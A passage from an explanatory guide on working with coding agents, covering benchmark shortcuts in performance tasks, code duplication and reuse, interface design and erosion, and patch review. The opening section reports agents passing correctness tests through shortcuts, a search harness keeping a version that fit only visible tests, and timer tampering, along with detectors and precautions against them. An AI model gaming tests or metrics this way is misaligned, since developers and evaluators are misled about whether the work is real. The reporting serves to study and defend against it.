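Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's creators, built HackDetector to look for such patches. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a written standard for what counts as a real improvement. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. Shetty and Jain refined the system by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand.

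Passing the correctness tests is not enough to show that a speedup is real. For some models, up to 30% of attempts were shortcuts that passed those tests. The average across models was 18%, or 30% including shortcuts that failed the tests. Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup removed many of these shortcuts, since crude tricks often weren't fast enough. GSO's leaderboard now shows a second score that excludes detected shortcuts. The rates describe models from 2025 and depend on another model's judgment, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents take shortcuts.

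More searching doesn't necessarily help. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, a search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. The agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of those tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program replaced it with a version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A harness that keeps the fastest patch could fail in the same way.

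Evaluators can make shortcuts harder. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, checks correctness on randomized inputs, clears a memory cache before each timed run, and looks for tampering with the timer. Developers can take similar precautions by keeping the timing script where the agent can't edit it and running the final check on new data.

### When specialization is legitimate

Fitting a program to its workload is a normal part of performance work. In profile-guided optimization, for example, a compiler uses records of typical runs to decide which parts of a program to make fastest. If nearly all of the company's customers have fewer than a hundred orders, it is sensible to make the export especially fast for them.

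The same change can be good engineering in one setting and a shortcut in another. A useful test proposed in *PERFOPT-Bench* is to replace the inputs with equivalent ones and see whether the program is still fast. A faster code path for customers with few orders would pass, as long as customers with many orders still got correct files. A patch that recognized the developer's million test records and returned a file prepared in advance would fail.

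Storing finished files can be a legitimate way to speed up the service, though. If clients download the same monthly report many times, the service could save the first copy and reuse it until the records change. The developer would then have to time both the first download and later ones, and check that updating an order produces a new file.

Whether a speedup counts as real is sometimes a matter of judgment. o4-mini's Python replacement for a NumPy operation covered only a few special cases. That could be worthwhile in a company's own program that used only those cases, but it would leave much of the problem unsolved in a library with many kinds of users. A single expert reviewed the suspicious results in *PERFOPT-Bench*, and the researchers acknowledge that some borderline decisions are open to interpretation.

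The answer depends on how people will use the software, so the developer should give it in the request. For the export, the developer could specify that speed matters most for clients with more than 100,000 records, that smaller exports may slow down by up to 5%, and that every file must match the old version's output.

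## Getting an agent to reuse code that already exists

Coding agents often rewrite functions that a project already has, including ones they have just read. In a September 2026 benchmark, about half of the test projects contained duplicated logic after five changes, and the agents' test results didn't reveal it. Giving agents a short list of available functions helps a lot, as does telling them to search for existing code before writing more. But some duplication is harmless, and sharing code too readily also causes problems.

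### How a copied rule goes wrong

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add the accounting team's XML format to the customer export. The spreadsheet exporter already formats the last-order date. It converts the time to the customer's time zone, writes the day, month and year, and leaves the cell blank if the customer has never ordered. The agent reads this code and writes its own version in the XML exporter. Both versions ignore daylight saving time, and no test covers that.

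In the summer, a client complains that some orders placed just after midnight show the previous day's date. Another developer fixes the spreadsheet exporter and closes the complaint. The XML file is still wrong, so the accounting team's records now disagree with the client's spreadsheet. If both exports had used a shared function, the developer's fix would have corrected the XML file too.

This happens in real software. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues asked the developers of five systems about more than 700 groups of similar code whose copies differed, and the developers confirmed 107 faults (*Do Code Clones Matter?*, 2017, first published in 2009).

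Other research has found less harm from copied code. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) found faults in 17% of the differing copies in three systems at a German company. Developers there changed most of the copies at the same time, which suggests that they knew about them. The paper also cites a study of four open-source projects in which most bugs were unrelated to copied code.

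An agent's duplicates may be worse than a person's. A developer who copies and pastes code knows, at least for a while, that there are two versions, and a text search will find both. An agent may write the same logic with different names and structure, so the developer may never learn that the second version exists.

### Whether agents duplicate more than people

Evidence from real projects is mixed. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, using a model to score how closely the new functions in each pull request resembled functions the project already had. The highest score in each pull request averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Results from one project may not generalize, and a function that resembles an existing one isn't always redundant.

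Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found the opposite when they matched 7,471 AI-generated files with older, human-written files from the same repositories. Duplication across files was 27% in the human code and 13% in the AI code. But they identified AI code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", so most of it came from chatbots, and developers had chosen and often edited it. Their tool also detects duplication by matching text, so it would miss logic that an agent had rewritten.

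The software company GitClear and its partner GitKraken analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication had risen 81% from before AI tools, and calls to other functions in new code had fallen 35%. But only a quarter of the code changes involved AI, and much else about software development changed in those years.

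None of these studies can establish whether an agent should have reused a particular function. A benchmark can provide better evidence, because its designers can build each task around existing functions.

### 75 projects, five changes each

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 task chains in five Python libraries. Each chain has five requests, or turns, and each turn asks for a new module in the same library. A fresh agent session handles each turn, but the code from earlier turns stays in the repository.

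To create a turn, a language model follows the calls between a library's internal functions and collects a few that belong together. It then writes a request that needs them but doesn't name them, a reference solution that calls them, and tests that use the solution's actual output. The functions that the reference solution calls are the reuse targets. From the second turn on, these include functions that the agent wrote in earlier turns. The request lists the agent's earlier functions, describes what they do and encourages the agent to use them, but leaves out their source code.

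RepoReuse has three main measures:

- **Reading** is the share of targets whose source code the agent opened during the turn, even if it saw only one line.
- **Reuse** is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls.
- **Duplication** is the share of chains in which the agent has rewritten at least one target. A rewrite means that the new code doesn't call the target but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. If the date function relies on five others, for example, new code that calls four of them but not the date function would count. Targets that call fewer than three functions are exempt.

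Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns. These are the averages across the eight combinations:

| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library code read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library code reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Although the agents read less over time, they reused almost as much library code at the end as at the start. Ma and colleagues suggest that by then the agents could see from their own earlier code how to call a library function, without opening the function.

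Agents may not have become more likely to duplicate code as the chains went on, even though the share of chains with duplicates rose. A chain counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onward, so that share can never fall. If every turn had the same 13.8% chance of introducing a chain's first duplicate, about 52% of chains (1 − 0.862⁵) would have one by turn 5, which is very close to the measured 50.8%.

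In the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash had left duplicates in 25% of chains by turn 5, compared with 69% for Qwen3.7-plus. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but none of them was among the four tested.

The benchmark also measures reuse against a single reference solution, so an agent that solved the task well with different library functions would get no credit for reusing them.

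### Finding a function and using it

An agent may fail to reuse the date rule because it never opens the file that contains it, or it may read the rule and write another one anyway. Better search would help only in the first case.

When agents failed to reuse their own functions, they had mostly found them but not used them. In every combination of model and harness, they opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions from earlier turns, yet by turn 5 they left almost a third of them unused. With library code, failure to find it was a bigger part of the problem. The combinations that read more library code generally reused more, and agents were more likely to use a function they had read.

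In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function for the plotting library seaborn that centers numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. The next request asked for summaries of centered values and listed this function. The agent read all of the function's source code, then wrote the centering logic again as part of a 262-line module. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines, and both solutions passed all ten tests.

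The earlier function may have been awkward to reuse. It returned plain rows of values, while the new code worked with a table, so the agent would have had to convert the rows back into a table. That would fit an audit of code written with agent-designed libraries, which attributed most of the excess to rigid or hard-to-use interfaces.

In tests with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, Ma and colleagues also varied the information in the request about earlier turns. The repository always contained the agent's earlier code.

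| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Relevant library code read | Chains with duplicates by turn 5 | Turns passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| List of names, inputs, results and behavior | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

Supplying the complete source code removed any difficulty in finding it, but did not increase reuse compared with supplying no information. The list more than doubled reuse. It may have worked because it was short, or because, unlike the source code, it came with explicit encouragement to reuse the functions. All three versions included a general instruction to reuse existing modules, so that instruction evidently isn't enough on its own.

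However, agents that received the list opened about half as many files as those with no information, and their reuse of library code fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. They seem to have relied on the list instead of exploring. A developer who lists only the recent export functions might therefore make the agent less likely to find the older date module.

### More reasoning and firmer instructions

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how well agents design libraries. One part, LibraryUseBench, instead gives different agents the same established, human-written libraries, such as pandas and Beautiful Soup, which extracts data from web pages. It has 242 programming problems covering 15 libraries and four languages.

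For each problem, the score is

score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity

The simplicity score compares the agent's program with an expert's on four measures of size and complexity. A program that matches the expert's gets 1, and one that is twice as large on every measure gets 0.5. The benchmark reports average scores multiplied by 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest of the eight models, at 66.9.

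Orlanski and colleagues then tested one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with different levels of reasoning effort (how much it thinks as it works) and with prompts that varied in how firmly they told it to use the library.

| Reasoning effort | Instructions | Tests passed | Library files read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Firmest | 51.4% | 2.0 | 27.8 |
| Medium | Firmest | 69.6% | 5.7 | 38.9 |
| High | Firmest | 84.5% | 14.8 | 45.5 |
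| High | Medium | 85.7% | 10.0 | 44.3 |
| High | Mild | 87.3% | 7.5 | 36.5 |
| High | Minimal | 85.9% | 3.5 | 37.0 |

More effort mainly made the programs more correct, while firmer instructions made them simpler and left correctness about the same. With the minimal instructions, Luna's programs scored 48.7 out of 100 for simplicity, not much better than its 44.3 with no library. The firmest instructions raised the score to 60.4.

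The wording mattered more than the emphasis. The mild version already said that the agent "must" use the library as much as possible and suggested reading the documentation first. This helped Luna find more of the library features in the expert's solution, cutting the share it never saw from 36% to 14%. But the share it saw and didn't use rose from 9% to 22%, and the score didn't improve.

The medium version required the agent to search before choosing a function, to write by hand only what it had confirmed the library lacked, and afterwards to replace any of its own code that the library could handle. The score rose by almost eight points. These instructions were given together, so it's unclear which of them helped most. Even with the firmest version, the agent saw but did not use 17% of the features.

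### Searching for names the model expects

In 24% of attempts with the minimal instructions, Luna never opened the library. It usually still used the library from memory, and all of these attempts involved well-known libraries. Relying on memory won't work for a company's private code, which the model has probably never seen.

When agents did search, they mostly looked for names they expected to exist. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like the names of functions or other parts of code, and at most 20% shared a word with the task. In a private repository, an agent might search for `format_date`, find nothing and write a new function when the team already has one that does the same thing, called `customer_day`.

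Agents also decided too quickly that a feature was missing. One problem used tantivy, a text-search library, and needed stemming, which lets a search for "run" also find "running". At low effort, Luna searched for "Stemmer" but displayed only the first 100 lines of results, and the part it needed came later. It concluded that the library had no stemming and scored 0. All six attempts at medium or high effort used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

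In a sample of 150 attempts, when an agent first claimed that a library lacked something, it had searched for it only 22% to 38% of the time. So when an agent says that no suitable function exists, the developer should ask what it searched for.

### What to put in the request

Some of the steps these experiments suggest have direct support, while others are only reasonable guesses.

| Step | Have researchers tested it? |
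|---|---|
| List the existing functions that fit the task, say where they are and what they return, and ask the agent to use them | Yes, for an agent's own earlier functions, with one model, but not separately from the encouragement |
| Have the agent match each requirement to an existing function, or confirm by searching that there is none, before it writes code | Yes, but only as part of the firmest instructions in LibraryUseBench |
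| Have the agent reread its new code and replace anything that an existing function can do | Yes, also as part of a package, though agents often skipped the check |
| Use high reasoning effort | Yes, with one model, and it mainly improved correctness |
| Have the agent search for words from the task, sample output and similar features, as well as likely function names | No |
| Test that both exporters show the same date for the same order | No, and this would catch a faulty copy without preventing it |

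For the XML exporter, the developer could name the date function and its file, then tell the agent that the list is incomplete and to check how the spreadsheet exporter handles every other field. That might avoid the drop in exploration that Ma and colleagues saw, though nobody has tested it. Before the agent writes any code, the developer could also ask it for a short table that pairs each XML field with an existing function or with the searches that found none. Checking the table takes a minute, and correcting the plan is easier than removing a duplicate later.

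### When a copy is the better choice

Many experienced programmers would object to reusing code at every opportunity. Metz, in *The Wrong Abstraction*, argues that "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction". A programmer notices two similar pieces of code and merges them into one function. Later, someone needs slightly different behavior, so they add a parameter and a condition. After several such changes, the function is hard to understand and easy to break. Metz recommends copying the code back into each place that uses it, deleting what each place doesn't need, and starting again.

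This could easily happen with the export. The spreadsheet needs a readable date in the customer's time zone, while the partner company's feed might need a standard format in universal time. A single function for both would need options for the time zone, the format and missing values, and a change made for the partner could break the spreadsheet. Endler points out in *Repeat Yourself* that a developer can change a copy without worrying about the rest of the code.

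But Metz mainly warns against keeping a shared function after it has stopped fitting. Drapper, another programmer, notes that Metz never argues against creating one. Terrible Software's *Duplication Is Not the Enemy* (2025), which defends some duplication, recommends sharing parsing, validation and formatting helpers immediately, because they are narrow and have a clear purpose. The date rule is a good example, and the centering function that DeepSeek rewrote is probably another, since the new task needed the same calculation.

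The objection is stronger against instructions like those in LibraryUseBench. That benchmark rewards short programs and doesn't measure how easy they are to maintain, so an agent following its firmest prompt might use an existing function for a job it doesn't fit. In RepoReuse, many of the targets are undocumented internal functions. Calling them from inside the same library is normal, but calling them from another team's project would be risky because their maintainers may feel free to change them.

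Two pieces of code generally belong in one function if they should always change together. The time-zone conversion should be shared, because a correction to the company's handling of daylight saving time should change every export. Each exporter can have its own line for writing out the date, since a switch from slashes to dashes for the partner should change only the partner's feed. The agent can't reliably infer from the code which parts should change together, so the developer should include this in the request. If the team keeps two copies, a comment in each pointing to the other helps the next developer or agent fix both.

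## Designing interfaces and structure that later work can extend

Coding agents can design usable interfaces, especially for common problems with well-known solutions, but the structure of their code tends to get worse as they extend it. In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, the best agent when the benchmark launched passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. Asking for clean code improves the agent's initial code but does little to slow the decline in structure. Measuring complexity while the agent works nearly removes the measured decline, though largely because the agent splits big functions into smaller ones.

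### A second and third export format

Suppose a customer export already writes a spreadsheet, and the accounting team now wants XML. The quickest way to add it is to make the existing function check the format and write either a tag or a cell. The function needs a check everywhere the formats differ: at the start of the file, for each field, for dates, for missing values and at the end. The tests pass, but when a partner company asks for a feed in another format, the agent has to find all five places and add another branch to each.

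Alternatively, the agent could define an interface of three functions that every format must supply: `start`, `write_record` and `finish`. The export code reads the database and calls these functions, so it contains nothing about tags and the XML format doesn't depend on where the records come from. Adding the partner's feed then means writing one new file.

This only works if the agent gets some small decisions right. Suppose the export code passes every field as formatted text, because the spreadsheet and the XML file both show dates as day, month and year. The partner wants the exact time of the last order, which that text doesn't include. The partner also wants the number of records on the first line, so the export code would have to count them first and pass the total to `start`. An agent that had considered all three formats would probably have passed a time value and a count, but one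 that had seen only the spreadsheet would have had no reason to.

A good abstraction fits several real uses, hides the details those uses don't need, and survives requirements that its author didn't foresee. These aims can conflict. Passing the whole database record to the code for every format would suit almost any use, but it would hide nothing, so renaming a database column could break every format.

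An interface's own tests show little about how well later work can extend it, so researchers have to judge the design by watching an agent build on it. They can have the agent that designed the interface extend its own work, or give that work to other agents.

### Agents that have to extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it starts a new session with the existing code and new requirements, but without the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's outward behavior, such as its commands and output, so the agent chooses the structure.

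One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it later. One agent made the same mistake as the quick XML patch in the export example. By the last checkpoint, it had put nearly all the decisions in one 117-line function, with a branch for each kind of search.

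GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models tested, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. These strict scores may understate the agents' design ability, because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones. A single early mistake, which the agent is never told about, can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and the core tests, which cover behavior that the requirements state or show, at 66.8%. Many of the other failures were probably missed edge cases, which can happen however the code is structured.

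Newer models have barely improved on the strict score. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*. In November 2026, it listed GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, GPT-6 Sol at 15.3%, Opus 5.5 at 14.3% and Fable 5.1 at 13.3%. GPT-6 Astra's score amounts to 32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5.

### Structural erosion

Pass rates don't show what happens to the code, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. They started with each function's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through it, or roughly one plus the number of decisions it makes. They then gave each function a mass:

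mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the export's main function has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and three helper functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The main function's mass is 16 × 10 = 160, and each helper's is 4 × 5 = 20. Erosion is 160 / 220, or 73%.

If the agent adds the partner's feed as five more branches and 21 more lines in the main function, that function's mass rises to 21 × 11 = 231, and erosion rises to 79%. If the agent instead writes three new functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 3, erosion falls to 160 / 256, or about 63%.

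An agent can also lower the erosion score without improving the design. The main function has 15 decision points. Splitting it into two functions with complexities of 9 and 8 would put both below the cutoff and reduce erosion to zero, even though all 15 would remain. Low erosion is therefore only weak evidence of good design, though a high score is still a fair warning sign.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In a problem called forge, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, and the agent never wrote a helper for them.

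For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 changes from each history. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code. Among the repositories where they could measure a trend, erosion rose over time in 53%. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, averaged 0.19 in the repositories and 0.44 in the agents' code.

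The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The repositories had maintainers, who presumably reviewed changes and cleaned up old code. The agents worked alone, and their instructions were to implement the specification, with no mention of quality. A team that asks agents for good structure and checks their work should see a smaller difference.

Newer models have improved unevenly on these measures. At extra-high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra had half the verbosity of GPT-5.5 (0.16 against 0.32) but slightly higher erosion (0.56 against 0.49). According to Snorkel AI, Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at extra-high effort, but the extra-high setting cost about four times as much and the model solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

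Training may partly explain why agents write too much code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, cites research showing that models trained on human preferences earn higher rewards largely by writing longer answers. It also cites a bias toward length in GRPO, the group-comparison method used to train DeepSeek-R1. But neither line of research looked at code quality.

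### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks leave out the developers who might notice a bad structure and fix it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. It then compared how the two groups changed over the same months, which removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affected everyone.

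In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted, with warnings from an automatic code checker rising by 30% on average and total code complexity by 42%. Duplication did not change significantly, although the checker, like the tool that Mao and colleagues used, looks only for matching code.

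A project's total complexity and number of warnings grow with its size. He and colleagues ran a second analysis, which tracked how size, speed and quality affected one another, and found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings beyond what the extra code explained. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects, much less than 42%, which suggests that the code was harder to follow as well as longer.

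The effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor configuration files also made most of the changes, so Cursor was probably the cause. But a configuration file shows only that someone tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. The agents were primitive by current standards. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, near the end of the adoption period.

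### Libraries for other agents to use

An agent that extends its own code is the only user of its design, whereas a library has to suit people or agents who had no part in writing it. LibraryDesignBench, which Orlanski and colleagues introduced alongside LibraryUseBench, tests whether agents can design for such users.

In the design phase, an agent has four hours to write a library without internet access. It receives a list of required capabilities and two or three example uses, and chooses the interface itself. One task is to write a Rust library for reading command-line options. Three cheaper models then write programs with the finished library, such as a tool whose two subcommands share a group of options. The programming problems and the scoring, which rewards correct and simple programs, are the same as in LibraryUseBench. Each agent builds all 15 libraries three times.

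| Designer of the library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 86.1% | 62.7 | 47.5 |
| People (established library) | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 |
| No library | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 |

The programs passed about the same share of tests in every row but differed in how much code they needed, so tests alone would not have distinguished the best library from no library. Programs that used DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries were more complicated than programs written from scratch.

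Opus 5.5's impressive lead over the established libraries doesn't mean that it designs better libraries than people do, because Opus was writing for this test. It knew that coding agents would be the main users and saw a few of the programs they would have to write. The established libraries have to serve many other uses, and their maintainers can't easily change an interface that thousands of projects depend on. The designer also never has to add a feature later, so the benchmark tests whether a library fits several uses but not whether it can be extended to meet new requirements.

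A harness may affect design while barely changing the pass rate. Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, but only 39.9 in Claude Code, although the share of tests passed fell by just 1.2 points. GPT-6 Astra lost only one point when switched to Codex.

### Rigid and wordy interfaces

To find out why programs were longer than the expert's, Orlanski and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna examine 810 programs that had passed only some of their tests. For each one, Luna identified the smallest library change that would have prevented the extra code.

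In 64% of cases, the library had roughly the right capability, but its interface was rigid or required too much code. A missing capability was the main cause in only 14%. In another 18%, the library offered a simpler way that the agent hadn't found or understood. Luna judged each case once and no human checked the judgments, so these shares are approximate.

The most common fault, in 27% of cases, was an operation that ordered, rounded, formatted or handled errors in a fixed way, with no option to change it. The export has this fault if it passes dates as already formatted text, because the partner's developer then has to bypass the interface to get the exact time. The next most common fault, in 20%, was requiring several calls in sequence for a job that one call could have done. If the code for every format had to open the file, set the text encoding, write the column names and close the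 file, each team would write the same dozen lines.

Reviewers don't usually look for faults like these. The code works and has every listed capability, so the trouble appears only when someone has a slightly different need, and the designers often hadn't thought beyond the list. The instructions for the command-line library were to include whatever users would reasonably expect, but 24 of the 33 agent-written libraries gave no easy way to accept shortened option names, such as `--verb` for `--verbose`. On programs that needed this feature, those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than the others.

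### When there is no known design to copy

In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main abstractions of the established library, presumably from memory. For the command-line library, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both imitated clap, the usual choice in Rust. A programmer can use clap by chaining small calls, or by listing the options in a data structure and letting the library generate the rest. Both agents copied the chained calls, although the expert programs used the second style, which is shorter.

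Copying is sensible for a common problem. Years of use have exposed the weaknesses of clap's design, and human engineers borrow from it too. But the result is weak evidence of how well an agent would design an interface for a problem that few people have had. All 15 tasks were chosen because a mature library existed, so the high scores may depend on the agent remembering a good design.

Evidence about less familiar problems is thin. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer's account of using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 mostly on Python code, reports that the agent would pass 10 to 20 related arguments to a function separately instead of grouping them, and would build functions around abstractions that fit the subject poorly. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. But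 when the developer asked GPT-5.6, at its highest setting, to look hard at a difficult design problem, it produced a good design that fit the subject well. At least in that case, the model was able to design well but needed to be prompted to do so.

Most company software mixes familiar and unfamiliar design problems. Many programs let developers add new file formats, so an agent will probably get the general design of an export interface right. But it has no example to copy for questions such as whether two merged customer accounts count as one record or two. Developers' time is better spent on those decisions than on naming the interface's functions.

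### Written guidance and complexity reports

The easiest remedy is to ask the agent for better code. In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that told the agent to avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and needless checks, and another that told it to plan first and tidy up at the end.

| Model | Erosion: plain prompt | Erosion: clean-code prompt | Erosion: plan-first prompt | Every test passed: plain, clean-code, plan-first |
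|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2%, 11.2%, 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7%, 9.2%, 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8%, 9.2%, 8.2% |

The clean-code prompt reduced erosion by about a third to more than half, mostly by giving the code a better starting point. The structure then declined at much the same rate as without the prompt, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. The two prompts also raised costs by an average of 12% and usually lowered the share of checkpoints where every test passed. Perhaps the rules influence how an agent lays out a new program, but when it later adds a feature, adding another branch is still the smallest change that works.

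Repeated feedback seems to work better. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), the harness measured the code after each turn in which the agent changed it. It then sent the agent a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6, with a request to simplify them. A comparison group received reminders equally often but without the measurements.

On SlopCodeBench, the reports kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 with reminders alone and close to zero with the reports. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminders accounted for most of the reduction, cutting erosion by 0.38, and the measurements removed most of what remained.

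Much of this improvement came from splitting functions, as when the export's main function was cut in two. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. The agents also simplified some code, since total branching in those models' programs fell by 14% to 21%. But an agent can't learn from the reports that its interface discards the time of an order. That mistake affects every format that depends on the interface, even if the functions are short and simple.

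Another option is an AI reviewer that considers which parts of the code belong together. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares such a reviewer with written instructions. The effect of the instructions depended on how the existing program was organized, and in one kind of program only the reviewer changed the structure.

### Example uses and trials by other agents

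In a LibraryDesignBench experiment on interface design, GPT-6 Astra designed each library twice, once with the usual instructions and once with detailed guidance to start from the programs others would want to write.

Under this guidance, the agent first sketched 10 to 15 programs of three to eight lines each, calling functions that didn't exist yet. It then designed an interface that would make those sketches work, and built it. Next, it was supposed to give other agents the same tasks, along with the library and its documentation but none of the reasoning behind the design. If one of them wrote a longer program than the sketch or guessed a function's name wrong, the first agent changed the library and tried again. The finished sketches became the library's examples.

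The average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, almost level with the established libraries, mainly because the programs became simpler. The cost of designing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24. The overlap in names between the new libraries and the established ones fell from 19.4% to 13.4%, and the new libraries replaced some of clap's chained calls with single calls that did a whole task. So agents can move away from a familiar design and still do slightly better. Orlanski and colleagues tested the guidance only as a package, so the gain could have come from the sketches, the trials, the examples or the other design advice.

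For the export, the developer could ask the agent to sketch the spreadsheet, XML and partner formats before it designs the interface. The partner sketch would show that the feed needs an exact time and a record count. Once the interface exists, a fresh session could write the analysts' compressed format using only the documentation. The developer could then ask the agent to add a made-up column and count how many files it has to edit. Nobody has tested whether this last step improves designs, but it takes a few minutes and gives an early hint of what next year's real column will require.

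### Whether design matters if agents maintain the code

Some programmers think this design work will soon be pointless. If agents write, debug and change all the code, people won't need to read it, just as most programmers no longer read the machine instructions a compiler produces. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes this view and the usual replies that people still have to debug and audit code, and that clear code is also easier for agents to work with.

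The evidence that agents benefit from tidy code is fairly weak. In SlopCodeBench, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and only a small one with its cost (0.17). Cost correlated more strongly with the number of lines (0.50). Chapados and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this question because they changed the structure deliberately. Even with erosion close to zero, correctness did not clearly change, and one of their analyses suggested that combining the complexity reports with reports on untested code slightly reduced correctness.

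So the objection may be right about some of the rules for keeping functions readable. However, these programs were tiny compared with a company's codebase, where an agent can't read everything before making a change. Orlanski and colleagues also cite a controlled comparison by Trivedi and Schmitt, in which agents processed more text and returned to more files when the code was harder to follow.

A poor interface makes agents write more code, though that doesn't always cost more at first. In LibraryDesignBench, agents spent $0.24 per program with an established library and $0.10 with no library, presumably because they had to read the library. Any savings from using the library would have to come later, when someone changes the programs, and the benchmark doesn't cover those changes.

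Agents may also need different designs from the ones people prefer. The guidance that helped GPT-6 Astra favored broad functions that do a whole job over the small, combinable ones that many programmers recommend. If that result holds up, some human conventions will matter less, but the choice of interface will still be just as important.

The objection is weakest where code connects to something the agent can't change. An agent can rewrite the export's internals in minutes if their structure turns out to be bad, but it can't rewrite the partner company's software, which reads the feed every night and depends on the fields staying where they are. A mistake in that format will be hard to correct no matter who maintains the code.

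## Judging whether a working change should be merged

Many patches that pass their tests aren't ready to merge. In a March 2026 study by METR, maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' test-passing patches, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human ones. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer agents do better, but on Senior SWE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that grades quality as well as correctness, over a third of the top model's correct solutions fail a fairly lenient quality check.

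### What the tests leave to the reviewer

Suppose an agent has made the customer export fast by replacing a million database queries with 200 larger ones, each fetching the orders of 5,000 customers. The tests pass, and a colleague has to decide whether to merge the change.

The colleague should check whether the change fits the project. If another part of the service already fetches orders in batches, the export should probably use that code. The change may also affect other code, for example if the agent edited a function shared with the monthly invoice job, which depends on getting the newest order first. The logic should be clear enough for the next developer to see how it handles a customer who has never ordered.

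The reviewer should also check the agent's tests. A test with only two made-up customers runs a single batch, so it would miss a bug that drops the first customer of every later batch. If the batch size matters, a comment should explain why. The last thing to check is resource use. Holding the orders of 5,000 customers in memory may be fine for one export but too much for ten at once.

Which check takes longest depends on the kind of work. These are judgments about the export, not measurements:

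| Request | Slowest check | Why |
|---|---|---|
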